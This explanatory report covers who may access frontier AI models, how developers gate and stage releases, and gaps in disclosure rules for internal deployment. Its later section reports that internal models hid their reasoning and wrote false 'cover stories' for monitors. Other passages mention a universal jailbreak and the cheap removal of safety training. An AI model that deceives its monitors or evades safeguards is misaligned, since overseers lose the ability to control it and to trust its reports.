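# Early decisions about who may access the most capable AI systems

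## What it means to have access to an AI system

Access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system means being able to use it, and some people have much more access than others. An engineer at the company that built the system can change how it behaves, while someone using the company's phone app can only type requests and read the replies. Developers decide who gets which degree of access, and governments have begun to take part in these decisions. The decisions matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can draft contracts, write software and answer questions about chemistry, whereas an older program might only have played chess.

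Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs next to nothing, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. Running a trained model is called inference, and the computing power it takes is called inference compute. Every question uses some, so a developer with many users needs many chips long after training ends.

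Most people use a frontier model by sending requests over the internet to the developer's computers, without ever holding the model's weights. This lets the developer add safeguards. It can train the model to decline harmful requests, run separate programs (classifiers) that screen for misuse, and write a system prompt, which gives the model instructions that apply to every conversation. It can also cap how much each person uses. Developers also run the same weights with most of these safeguards off. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request and which staff use for research. Two people who truthfully say they use the same model can therefore be using quite different tools.

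### The access tiers, from the inside out

An access tier is a group of users with the same rights to a model. Arrangements vary by company and contract, but six tiers cover nearly everyone.

| Access tier | Change standing instructions | Remove safeguards | Run many copies | Train a successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's leaders and staff | Yes, including the developer's own | Yes | Yes, within the company's computing power | Yes |
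| Government testers | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | For tests | No |
| Trusted partners | Their own only | Some, by agreement | Yes, for a fee | No |
| Paying customers | Their own only | No | Yes, for a fee | No, though some may adjust a model through the developer's service |
| General public | Little | No | Up to a usage limit | No |
| Holders of open weights | Yes | Yes | As many as their chips allow | Yes, starting from a weaker model |

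Internal deployment is the use of a company's own model by its staff for the company's work. According to Kwon and Casper, it can include reading private code, writing to experimental code, changing the system prompt, letting one AI system call on others, and launching training runs. No outside customer can launch the training runs that produce the next model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has said that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". Not every employee has all of these permissions. The company's leaders decide who gets them and set the terms for every tier of access beyond this one. Kwon and Casper point out that the public learns about internal use only when a company chooses to disclose it, so most of what outsiders know comes from remarks like Amodei's.

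Government testers are public bodies that examine models for dangers, often before release. Their main advantage over trusted partners is earlier access. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 provides for the government to have a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it, according to the Statement news article *Tech Giant Anthropic Echoes Musk With Call for Global AI Pause*. A covered frontier model is one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Testers may also have deeper access to the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI incidents, defines white-box access as possession of the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer made the model. Grey-box access covers logs, system prompts and traces of what the model did, but not the weights. Black-box access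 covers only inputs and outputs.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that the depth of access should depend on the release. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a significant jump in capability might call for grey-box access and substantial information from the developer. Current practice falls short of this. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party evaluations typically use black-box access, so an official tester may see little more of a model than customers later will. Shallow access can still be useful. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had, in a brief testing window, made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing the model's safeguards across the board.

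A trusted partner is an organisation that a developer or government selects to use a frontier model before its general release. Partners often also get a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on the same day. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and at first it went only to members of Project Glasswing, the company's programme for cyber defenders. Partners can therefore get help that ordinary customers cannot, such as help with finding and exploiting a software flaw. Partners do not hold the model's weights, and developers monitor their use. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for a later version, lists 30 days' retention of users' data for safety monitoring as the default.

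Paying customers, mostly businesses and software developers, use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send it requests. They can write standing instructions, build the model into a product, and run many copies at once if they can afford it. They also keep logs of what their copies did, which gives them a grey-box view of their own use. Some AI developers let customers fine-tune a model, meaning train it a little further on examples the customer supplies, without handing over the weights. Customers may not use the model to build a rival. They could try to do so through distillation, in which a "student" model learns by imitating the answers of a stronger "teacher", and Anthropic runs classifiers to detect it.

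The general public uses the same models through an app or website, where the company writes the standing instructions and sets a usage limit. The difference from the paying tier may hardly matter to someone with a question about a lease or a rash, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants a thousand copies of a model to read a thousand documents overnight.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and those who do have rights much like those of the developer's staff, though they are the furthest removed from the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer who hosts a model can do after release: monitor use, limit it, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards, and withdraw the model. The developer loses all these powers over any copy that someone downloads. The safeguards are also easy to remove.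 In an experiment that Toh and Jain cite, researchers undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Toh and Jain argue against publishing frontier weights, so they have reason to emphasize the losses, but Bengio and colleagues, who take no side on policy, also conclude that nobody can recall weights once they are public. Bengio and colleagues also describe real benefits. People can adapt an open-weight model to a minority language, study it closely, or run it on their own machines without sending private data to anyone.

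Holders of open weights do not have access to the best models. Early in 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. A capability gap is this kind of difference between the best model one group can use and the best model another can use. Hardware also limits these users, because they have the right to run unlimited copies but can run only as many as their chips can support.

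### Four decisions inside one release

Toh and Jain complain that debates about releasing AI conflate how capable a system may become with who may obtain it. The question of access needs to be divided further into who gets it, when, for which tasks, and with how much computing power. Anthropic decided each of these separately for its June 2026 launch.

Everyone could use Fable 5, but only organisations the company had selected could use Mythos 5. Identity vetting means granting access according to who the user is and what checks they have passed. By November 2026, security teams and life scientists could apply for the newer Mythos 5.2 through standing verification programmes.

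Timing was a matter of staged release, which means giving a model to successively larger groups. In April Anthropic had judged its first model of this class too dangerous for anyone but a small circle of defenders. A public version followed less than three months later, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted. The defenders had priority access in the meantime, the right to use or test a model before others. (The same term covers being served first when capacity is short.)

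Anthropic used domain gating, which restricts what a model will help with instead of who may use it. When classifiers flagged a request to Fable 5 as concerning cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the effect varied by field. A software firm doing ordinary work had Fable 5 at close to full strength, whereas a biologist with the same subscription got Opus 4.8 for most biology questions.

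Computing power was the tightest constraint for individuals. Subscription plans included Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, after which subscribers needed to buy credits to use it. Anthropic promised to put it back in the plans once it had the capacity. Business users paid by the token, a word or piece of a word. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, and double that for a mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as fast. At the standard price, a customer with $1 million to spend on output can buy 25,000 times as much as a customer with $40, although both belong to the same tier and hold the same rights.

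A developer that announces a model is "available to everyone" has said who can use it, but not whether a hospital's researchers can use it to study viruses or whether a small charity can afford more than an hour of it. The developer can also change any of these terms as long as it keeps the weights to itself. After the June launch, Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, and later restored it.

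### Superhuman advisors, and where things stand

Decisions about access would matter much more if the system were a superhuman advisor, an AI system that gives better advice on strategy, policy or science than the best human experts. Giving good advice takes a broader skill than solving problems. A system might prove theorems that no mathematician could and still advise a minister poorly on whether to sign a treaty, because that choice depends on judgments about people, interests and risks that cannot be proved.

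Such a system might arrive quickly if there were an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress when AI systems do most AI research. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The number of AI copies that developers could run was rising roughly 25-fold a year, because the world's inference compute was growing about 2.5-fold a year and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about 10-fold. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI systems do only a small share of research. But if they came to contribute as much as all human researchers combined, then a year later, on the same trend, they would contribute about 25 times as much as humans, before counting any gain from smarter models. The essay concludes that a century's worth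 of technological progress could then happen in less than ten years.

That conclusion depends on the trends of early 2025 continuing until parity and beyond, and limits on power and chip production could end them sooner. Progress would also be uneven. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly, while drug development would have to wait for slow experiments. According to the essay, even with superintelligent advisors, the speed of human thought and institutional timetables would delay good decisions.

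In December 2026 the public can buy access to strong frontier models, but not to the strongest. Anyone can pay to use Claude Fable 5.2, and vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI also have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported this, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. An Anthropic mathematician used one of the unreleased models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. None of these models yet far surpasses human intellect in virtually every field.

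## Why access is decided before superhuman advice exists

It is tempting to leave the question of who should have superhuman advisors until they exist, when they could help to answer it.

### The argument for waiting

Researchers call an AI system aligned if it reliably does what its designers intend and does not pursue goals of its own against its users or the public. Many people who expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, think alignment is the only problem that needs solving in advance. They consider work on access wasted if done now. In their view, a misaligned superintelligence will take control regardless of any rules about who may use it, while an aligned one will be better than people at designing such rules, so anything a committee drafts today is likely to be worse than what the system could suggest.

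The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse present and answer this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and they agree with part of it. Spending heavily today on searching for new drugs by hand may help only for the few years until AI does it better. They would also mostly postpone work on technologies that will probably come late, such as nanotechnology.

Others would hand over far more to AI systems. An essay in Forethought's newsletter favours giving decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral arguments, on the grounds that they are likely to be more virtuous than people, much smarter, and better at making hard choices quickly during an intelligence explosion. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out a more cautious plan. A developer short of time would hand over safety research and strategy to AI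 systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, while people would keep the long-run choices, such as how to govern the Earth.

Even someone who thinks misalignment is very likely has some reason to care about who gets access. A person who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 90% should still give the issue about a tenth of the weight it would otherwise have.

### Problems that come before the advisor

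MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that waiting fails whenever a problem, or the best chance of solving it, comes before aligned superintelligence. AI may distort public debate before anyone has AI good enough to help govern its effects. People who want power could use moderately capable AI to take control of a company or a country, and they would then control the stronger system that came later. Some problems can be postponed instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for the time being, so that superintelligence can help decide how to govern space.

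Nobody can wait for a superhuman advisor's advice before deciding who gets access to it, because someone has access as soon as the developer finishes building it. Even if it is never released, the developer's own staff have access.

Early rules also tend to last. Governments are now settling norms on autonomous weapons that could affect how many drones countries build later. The last significant international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Access rules could last too. Executive Order 14409 gives the US government a head start over trusted partners, which would extend to a superhuman advisor that passed the order's threshold, even though that threshold concerns hacking, not advice.

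Institutions are also slow. Treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence would not necessarily speed this up much. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, and replacing them takes months or longer, so most of the people in charge when a superhuman advisor arrives will have been in charge shortly before. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, in March 2025 a British or American civil servant doing sensitive work could not easily use the strongest models then available to the public. Changing the requirements, agreeing confidentiality terms with developers and training staff all take time, so a department that starts only once the advisor exists will get its help late.

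Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win, a condition that MacAskill and Moorhouse call a veil of ignorance. They imagine the United States and China each promising to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reaches superintelligence first. A party that dislikes risk would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them.

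A simple example shows why the offer to share lasts only until one country wins. Suppose one country has a 20% chance of winning everything and the other has an 80% chance, and they can agree in advance to split the total in those proportions. Each values a share at its square root, so each additional part of the total matters less than the one before. The weaker country values a guaranteed 20% at 0.45 and the gamble at 0.2, while the stronger values a guaranteed 80% at 0.89 and the gamble at 0.8, so both gain by signing. If the stronger country wins, it holds everything, which it values at 1. Keeping its promise would reduce that to 0.89, so it will share only if the promise still binds it.

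Rival developers could make a similar bargain about access, each promising to open its advisor to the others' users if it built one first. This works only between parties that might be first, so a country with no frontier developer has little to trade, and neither does the general public. The unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that there may also be little time to make such a bargain.

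MacAskill and Moorhouse leave open who will have superintelligent help. It could be the leaders of the AI companies, influential people in one country, a much wider public, or anyone if the weights are open. They worry that a small group with exclusive help would be hard to hold accountable, so they want access to be as wide as possible without adding to other catastrophic risks. They would still withhold dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a bioweapon. But they do not say why decisions about access could not be left to a superintelligent advisor, as the search for new drugs might be.

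### The access regress

Suppose a developer finishes a superhuman advisor and its chief executive asks it who else should have access. The advisor may give an excellent answer, but it had no part in the decision to give the chief executive access. Asking it whether the chief executive was the right person to consult it doesn't solve the problem, because someone needs access to ask that question too. People must therefore decide who the first user is without superhuman advice, even if they only follow the usual practice of letting a company's staff use what the company builds. The advisor can help with every later decision about access.

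This resembles the boundary problem in political theory, which is that a vote cannot settle who is entitled to vote in it. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, asks whether a referendum should take place in Northern Ireland or in the whole United Kingdom. An old-style Unionist thinks the whole kingdom should vote, while an Irish nationalist regards its boundaries as arbitrary, and both may be dedicated democrats. Access to an AI advisor raises a further difficulty, because people who are left out would have to argue for admission without its help, against people who have it.

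Under Redwood Research's plan, the AI systems would stay corrigible to some group of people, meaning that they would follow the group's orders, be honest with it, and let it change their instructions. The plan suggests "some component of the US government" as one possible group but leaves the choice open, because its technical parts do not depend on it. That is reasonable in a technical plan, but in practice somebody would have to choose the group before the handover, possibly in a great hurry. Redwood Research thinks that AI systems with a good start would have a high chance, perhaps over 90%, of managing the remaining risks with a lead of about a month over outside dangers.

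A developer could try to avoid the regress by building an AI that pursues good outcomes directly and takes orders from nobody. Redwood Research considers this substantially worse because it adds difficulties and risks. The builders would also still have to decide what the AI should count as good, or how it should find out, before it could advise them.

The regress shows only that people must make the first decision about access without superhuman advice. That decision would hardly matter if the first user promptly gave everyone else access.

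### Would the first choice matter for long?

If several companies build superhuman advisors at about the same time, a customer refused by one can go to another. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect an open market to favour honest and reliable models. But competition only helps customers whom some company is willing to serve. A government can impose the same restriction on every developer in the country, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept their strongest models in-house while competing with each other. Several small groups might get superhuman advice while everyone else waited. That would be safer than one group having it, since they could check one another, but it would not be broad access.

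In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber imagines a much better outcome, in which trustworthy advisors explain to the public that many people stand to lose from an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, and people find that they agree. This requires almost everyone to have a similarly good advisor, so that each person can expect others to reach the same conclusion. That condition would not be met if every company sold the public a weaker model than it used itself.

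An aligned advisor might recommend that its first user share access, and the user might listen, but this is not guaranteed, because alignment does not determine whose interests the advisor serves. MacAskill and Moorhouse contrast an advisor that helps a politician pursue narrow self-interest with one that refuses and advises only on outcomes that are good for society. The first kind would tell a user how to stay ahead if the user asked. Designers have not settled which kind to build. In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill and the host Rob Wiblin discuss whether AI systems should push people towards their better selves or do as they ask.

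People also do not reliably follow good advice. Government officials could already listen to impartial experts, yet they choose advisors largely by acquaintance, loyalty and ideology. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that superintelligent advice alone would change this. Politicians ask their advisors how to carry out a worldview, and seldom whether it is mistaken. An argument that would persuade someone after an enormous amount of reflection may not persuade them in a short conversation, just as it would be hard to explain online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. However, in an experiment the paper cites, brief conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Those people probably had little to lose by changing their minds, whereas the sole user of a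 superhuman advisor would give up a large advantage.

The holder could also share access later, once sharing was safe or the holder was rich enough not to mind. Anthropic, which earns money by selling access, did this with weaker systems when it followed its restricted Mythos release with the public Fable 5. This commercial motive to share would weaken if a company could make more by using an advisor privately than by selling its answers.

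Wealth might not make the holder generous either. Forethought estimates that billionaires have around $16 trillion in total, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. Forethought calls this weak evidence. It is even weaker evidence about access, because sharing an advisor may cost little money. The holder would find it harder to give up their lead over everyone else, and more money does not obviously make people care less about being ahead.

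Delay also gives the holder time to entrench its position. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) describes rulers who can at first secure their power for only ten years, but use those years to secure another 20, and then another 40. The result is lock-in, where an arrangement is very hard to change even if most people would prefer another. MacAskill hopes that good decisions could build on one another too. Leaders who paused AI development for a month might use that time to see that they needed longer, and a holder who shared a little might likewise come to share more. Jacob Watts, commenting on the essay, pointed out that rulers who entrench themselves need only keep their original motives, while the hopeful version depends on people changing theirs.

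A mistaken decision about access could matter even if the wait it causes is short. In ordinary times, waiting three months for a better advisor would be a nuisance. If an intelligence explosion packed a century's progress into a decade, those three months would contain two and a half years' worth. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply a tenfold speed-up to the Cuban missile crisis, which would then have lasted 31 hours and left President Kennedy 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. People outside the first group to get access might face choices at that speed without the help that insiders had. A three-month wait does little harm, however, if nobody makes an important, irreversible decision in that time, and it may be well worth it if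 defenders use it to repair vulnerable software.

### What the conclusion depends on

However fast AI improves, someone must have access to a superhuman system before it can advise on who should have access. Whether that first choice has lasting effects depends on how fast AI improves, how much better the insiders' advice is than everyone else's, and whether insiders are free to ignore it.

"Fast" progress here means progress faster than people can correct a mistake. A company can change its terms of access in a day, but a treaty may take years to amend, so even a moderate acceleration could outpace efforts to fix a bad treaty. If progress stays slow, legislatures, courts and competitors can fix a bad access rule in time, and a three-month head start remains a lead of about three months.

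For many questions, an advisor nearly as good as the insiders' may be good enough for the public, as a competent local solicitor is for most house sales. Early access would then be worth little. In a dispute between two parties, however, a small advantage in advice can decide the outcome. Even if both sides had the same model, one could get better advice if it could afford far more computing.

A law, a company board or the advisor's own design might require the holder to share access. For example, a court could order wider access, or the advisor could refuse to help anyone keep others out. It would then matter less who used the advisor first, and whoever wrote the law or the advisor's instructions would make the important early decision. They too would have to write them before they could get superhuman advice on what to include.

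## Models used only inside the company that built them

Every frontier model is first available only inside the company that built it, and staff sometimes start using it before it is finished. Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public, and that Anthropic gave its staff snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 while still training it.

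Most of these models go on sale eventually, but some never do. In a risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described a system it called Model 2, which its staff used heavily for coding, long autonomous tasks and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier that year. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. It said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to sell.

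### Why a developer keeps a model inside

A developer can run benchmarks on a new model without users, but it learns how the model behaves in long, messy work only when people use it for such work. Employees are convenient testers because the company knows who they are and can revoke their access if something goes wrong.

Security is another reason to keep a model internal. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can use it to attack other people's computers, or collect its answers to train a rival model. Keeping it internal prevents both, but a thief could still copy the weights from the company's own machines, so a developer may have to improve its security even for a model it never sells.

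Cost can also lead a company to keep a model internal. A very large model may need so many chips for each answer that few customers would pay the price, but still be worth running for a few thousand employees. The developer can then use it to train a smaller model, a technique called distillation, and sell that one. Outsiders would not necessarily know this. Partly for that reason, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) calls for companies to disclose how the models they keep are related to the models they sell.

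The most lasting reason for a company to keep a model internal is probably its use in the company's own research. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argue that a strong enough model lets an AI company automate the work of its AI researchers, its scarcest and most valuable labour. The company can then improve its next model sooner, and that model speeds up work on the one after. They call the result a "winner takes all" dynamic and expect companies to sell less of their best work as it takes hold, partly to keep competitors from learning what they have. This motive is hard to tell apart from caution, because a company could cite safety whether it withheld a model because it was dangerous or to stay ahead.

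### What staff can do that customers cannot

Staff who can use models without safeguards and launch training runs have their greatest advantage over customers in building better AI. Fortune (2026) reported in June that some requests to Claude Fable 5 about advanced AI development would silently go to a less capable model. An outside researcher who wanted help designing a new training method could therefore get a weaker model without knowing it, while Anthropic's own researchers were using its best models for the same kind of work. Researchers found the practice described in the model's system card, the safety document that Anthropic publishes with a release, and their complaints prompted the company to be more open about it.

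Charnock and colleagues use the term "privileged tasks" for work that includes AI research, generating training data, testing other models, and maintaining the systems on which a company trains and runs its models. OpenAI's researchers, for example, used the company's coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for new releases of Codex. Anthropic has reported an average fourfold gain in productivity among staff who used Claude Mythos Preview, the model it restricted to cyber defenders in April 2026. This does not make the company's research four times as fast, since experiments still need computing time, but it is a large advantage over a rival whose staff have to use older models.

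### What OpenAI and Anthropic withheld in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its own safety policy, and it slowed the release. Anthropic, by contrast, said that week that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

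Then OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Reuters reported in September that it had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The first Astra had been delayed over the cyber risk of customers using it, but the doubts about GPT-6.1 concerned what the model might do by itself, so they apply to staff use as well. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

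OpenAI also changed its rules for the stages before release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI hopes these documents will become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use, but admits that AI developers cannot yet make them as rigorous. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets different safeguards for three stages. Researchers first keep a new model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The company tests the model's alignment before wider staff use and monitors its behaviour closely afterwards. For public release, it adds protection against misuse at scale. A model needs a review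 before it moves from one stage to the next, so most OpenAI employees now wait for access too, except the researchers who build and test it.

On 24 November Mills reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some staff thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees said they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. Mills does not name the sources, so outsiders cannot judge how common each view is.

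Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive responded with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which announced several voluntary steps. Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that no security incident prompted the training delay.

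Outsiders had no way to check how much the delay hurt the company. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. Both readers were guessing, though each could be right about some companies.

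### How a delay in release becomes a gap in ability

Suppose that ability on some measure doubles every D months, and that the public gets each model L months after the company's staff do. The public's best model today is then the best one the staff had L months ago. The staff's best score has doubled L/D times since then, so it is now 2^(L/D) times the public's.

With a lag of six months and a doubling time of six months, the staff's model is twice as good as the customers' on that measure. If the doubling time falls to three months and the lag stays the same, it is four times as good. Customers are then further behind even though they wait no longer than before. To bring the gap back to a factor of two, the company would have to halve the lag to three months. In general, doubling the speed of progress squares the gap if the lag stays the same, so a factor of four would become 16.

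Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, were at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When the evaluators included models from every developer, they got 1.4. This lower figure could mean that Anthropic's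 earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The formula does not apply directly to this estimate because the evaluators measured progress with an index that combines many benchmarks, and scores on such an index rise by points rather than doubling at regular intervals. Their estimate does imply that about as much progress now occurs during a six-month lag as previously occurred during a one-year lag.

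A measure that does double regularly is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete half the time, judged by how long they take people. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to research that Pistillo cites. If the speed-up at Anthropic carried over to this measure, a lag of six months would produce these gaps:

| Speed-up over the earlier pace | Doubling time | Gap after a six-month lag |
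|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 months | 1.8 times |
| 1.1 times (lowest estimate) | 6.4 months | 1.9 times |
| 1.4 times (all developers' models included) | 5.0 months | 2.3 times |
| 1.9 times (central estimate) | 3.7 months | 3.1 times |
| 2.9 times (highest estimate) | 2.4 months | 5.6 times |

The lowest estimate would barely change the gap, and the highest would triple it. Even the central figure should be read cautiously, because it combines an industry-wide seven-month trend with a speed-up at one company. A model that can finish a software task three times as long also does not give advice three times as good. Most of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, unlike a minister's question about a treaty, so the gap in useful advice could be much smaller than the gap on benchmarks. It could also be larger where staff use a model without the safeguards that limit customers,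 a difference the formula leaves out.

The formula does help distinguish Anthropic's three steps. Pausing general release lengthens the lag. On the task-length measure, each extra month would widen the gap by about 10% at the old pace and about 21% at the central estimate. The other two steps slow the company's progress, so a given lag leaves the public less far behind.

The two delays may not slow AI progress much. Lifland (2026) modelled both in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The six-week training delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly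 all white-collar work by about four. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two views are compatible, since Amodei is describing a company's position relative to its competitors and Lifland is estimating when any company will reach these capabilities.

### What companies must disclose about internal use

California, New York and the European Union have rules that cover at least some internal use. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's signed the RAISE Act that December. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a code of practice explains how companies can comply. The table draws on Kwon and Casper's January 2026 comparison.

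| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | What the company reports | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, by name | Quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use; incidents within 15 days | A definition of "extensively", a term that helps to decide when duties begin; any register of the developers covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, by name | Quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use; incidents within 72 hours | The same definition; protection for whistleblowers |
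| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, but lawyers disagree | A detailed report when a model goes on the market; for internal systems, mainly a general safety framework; serious incidents at any stage | A clear line between exempt research and ordinary use |

The quarterly summaries that California and New York receive are confidential and leave out the underlying test results, and neither state can check them independently. California protects certain employees who report problems, which matters a good deal when only employees can see the model. New York requires developers to register, so the state knows which companies to ask, but the register does not list their internal models.

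In Europe the dispute is about whether the AI Act applies to these models. The Act covers a company that puts an AI system "into service", which can include service for its own use, and this suggests that a model used only inside the company counts. But the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market. Kwon and Casper read the scientific exemption narrowly, while Pistillo considers the overall question still open. A model that writes the company's software and helps its lawyers plainly has more than a scientific purpose. A model used only to design the company's next model is a much harder case, and that use would also widen the gap fastest.

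The code of practice asks developers to describe in a model's report how they have used the model, including to build and test other models. That would tell regulators a lot, but usually only once the model goes on sale. A company might never have to write such a report about a model it never sold. A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a larger gap because its enforcement applies only when a company releases a system.

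Timing is a weakness in all these rules. Regulators can usually tie a duty to a commercial product's version number or release date, but a developer can retrain an internal model every week and connect it to new tools without announcing anything. Neither state defines which changes require a new report before the next quarterly one, and the EU code lets the company decide which changes are "material". If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in one quarter as it did in six months when legislators were drafting these rules.

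Regulators also cannot ask about a system if they do not know it exists. Kwon and Casper call this a circular problem, since regulators need information to oversee a system, and only oversight could compel companies to provide it. They contrast this with the situation at American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see the monitoring data as it comes in.

Anthropic's August risk report shows how much the public can miss. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. The public sentence was defensible, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean well short of a doubling.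 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written after METR had read the private version, agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

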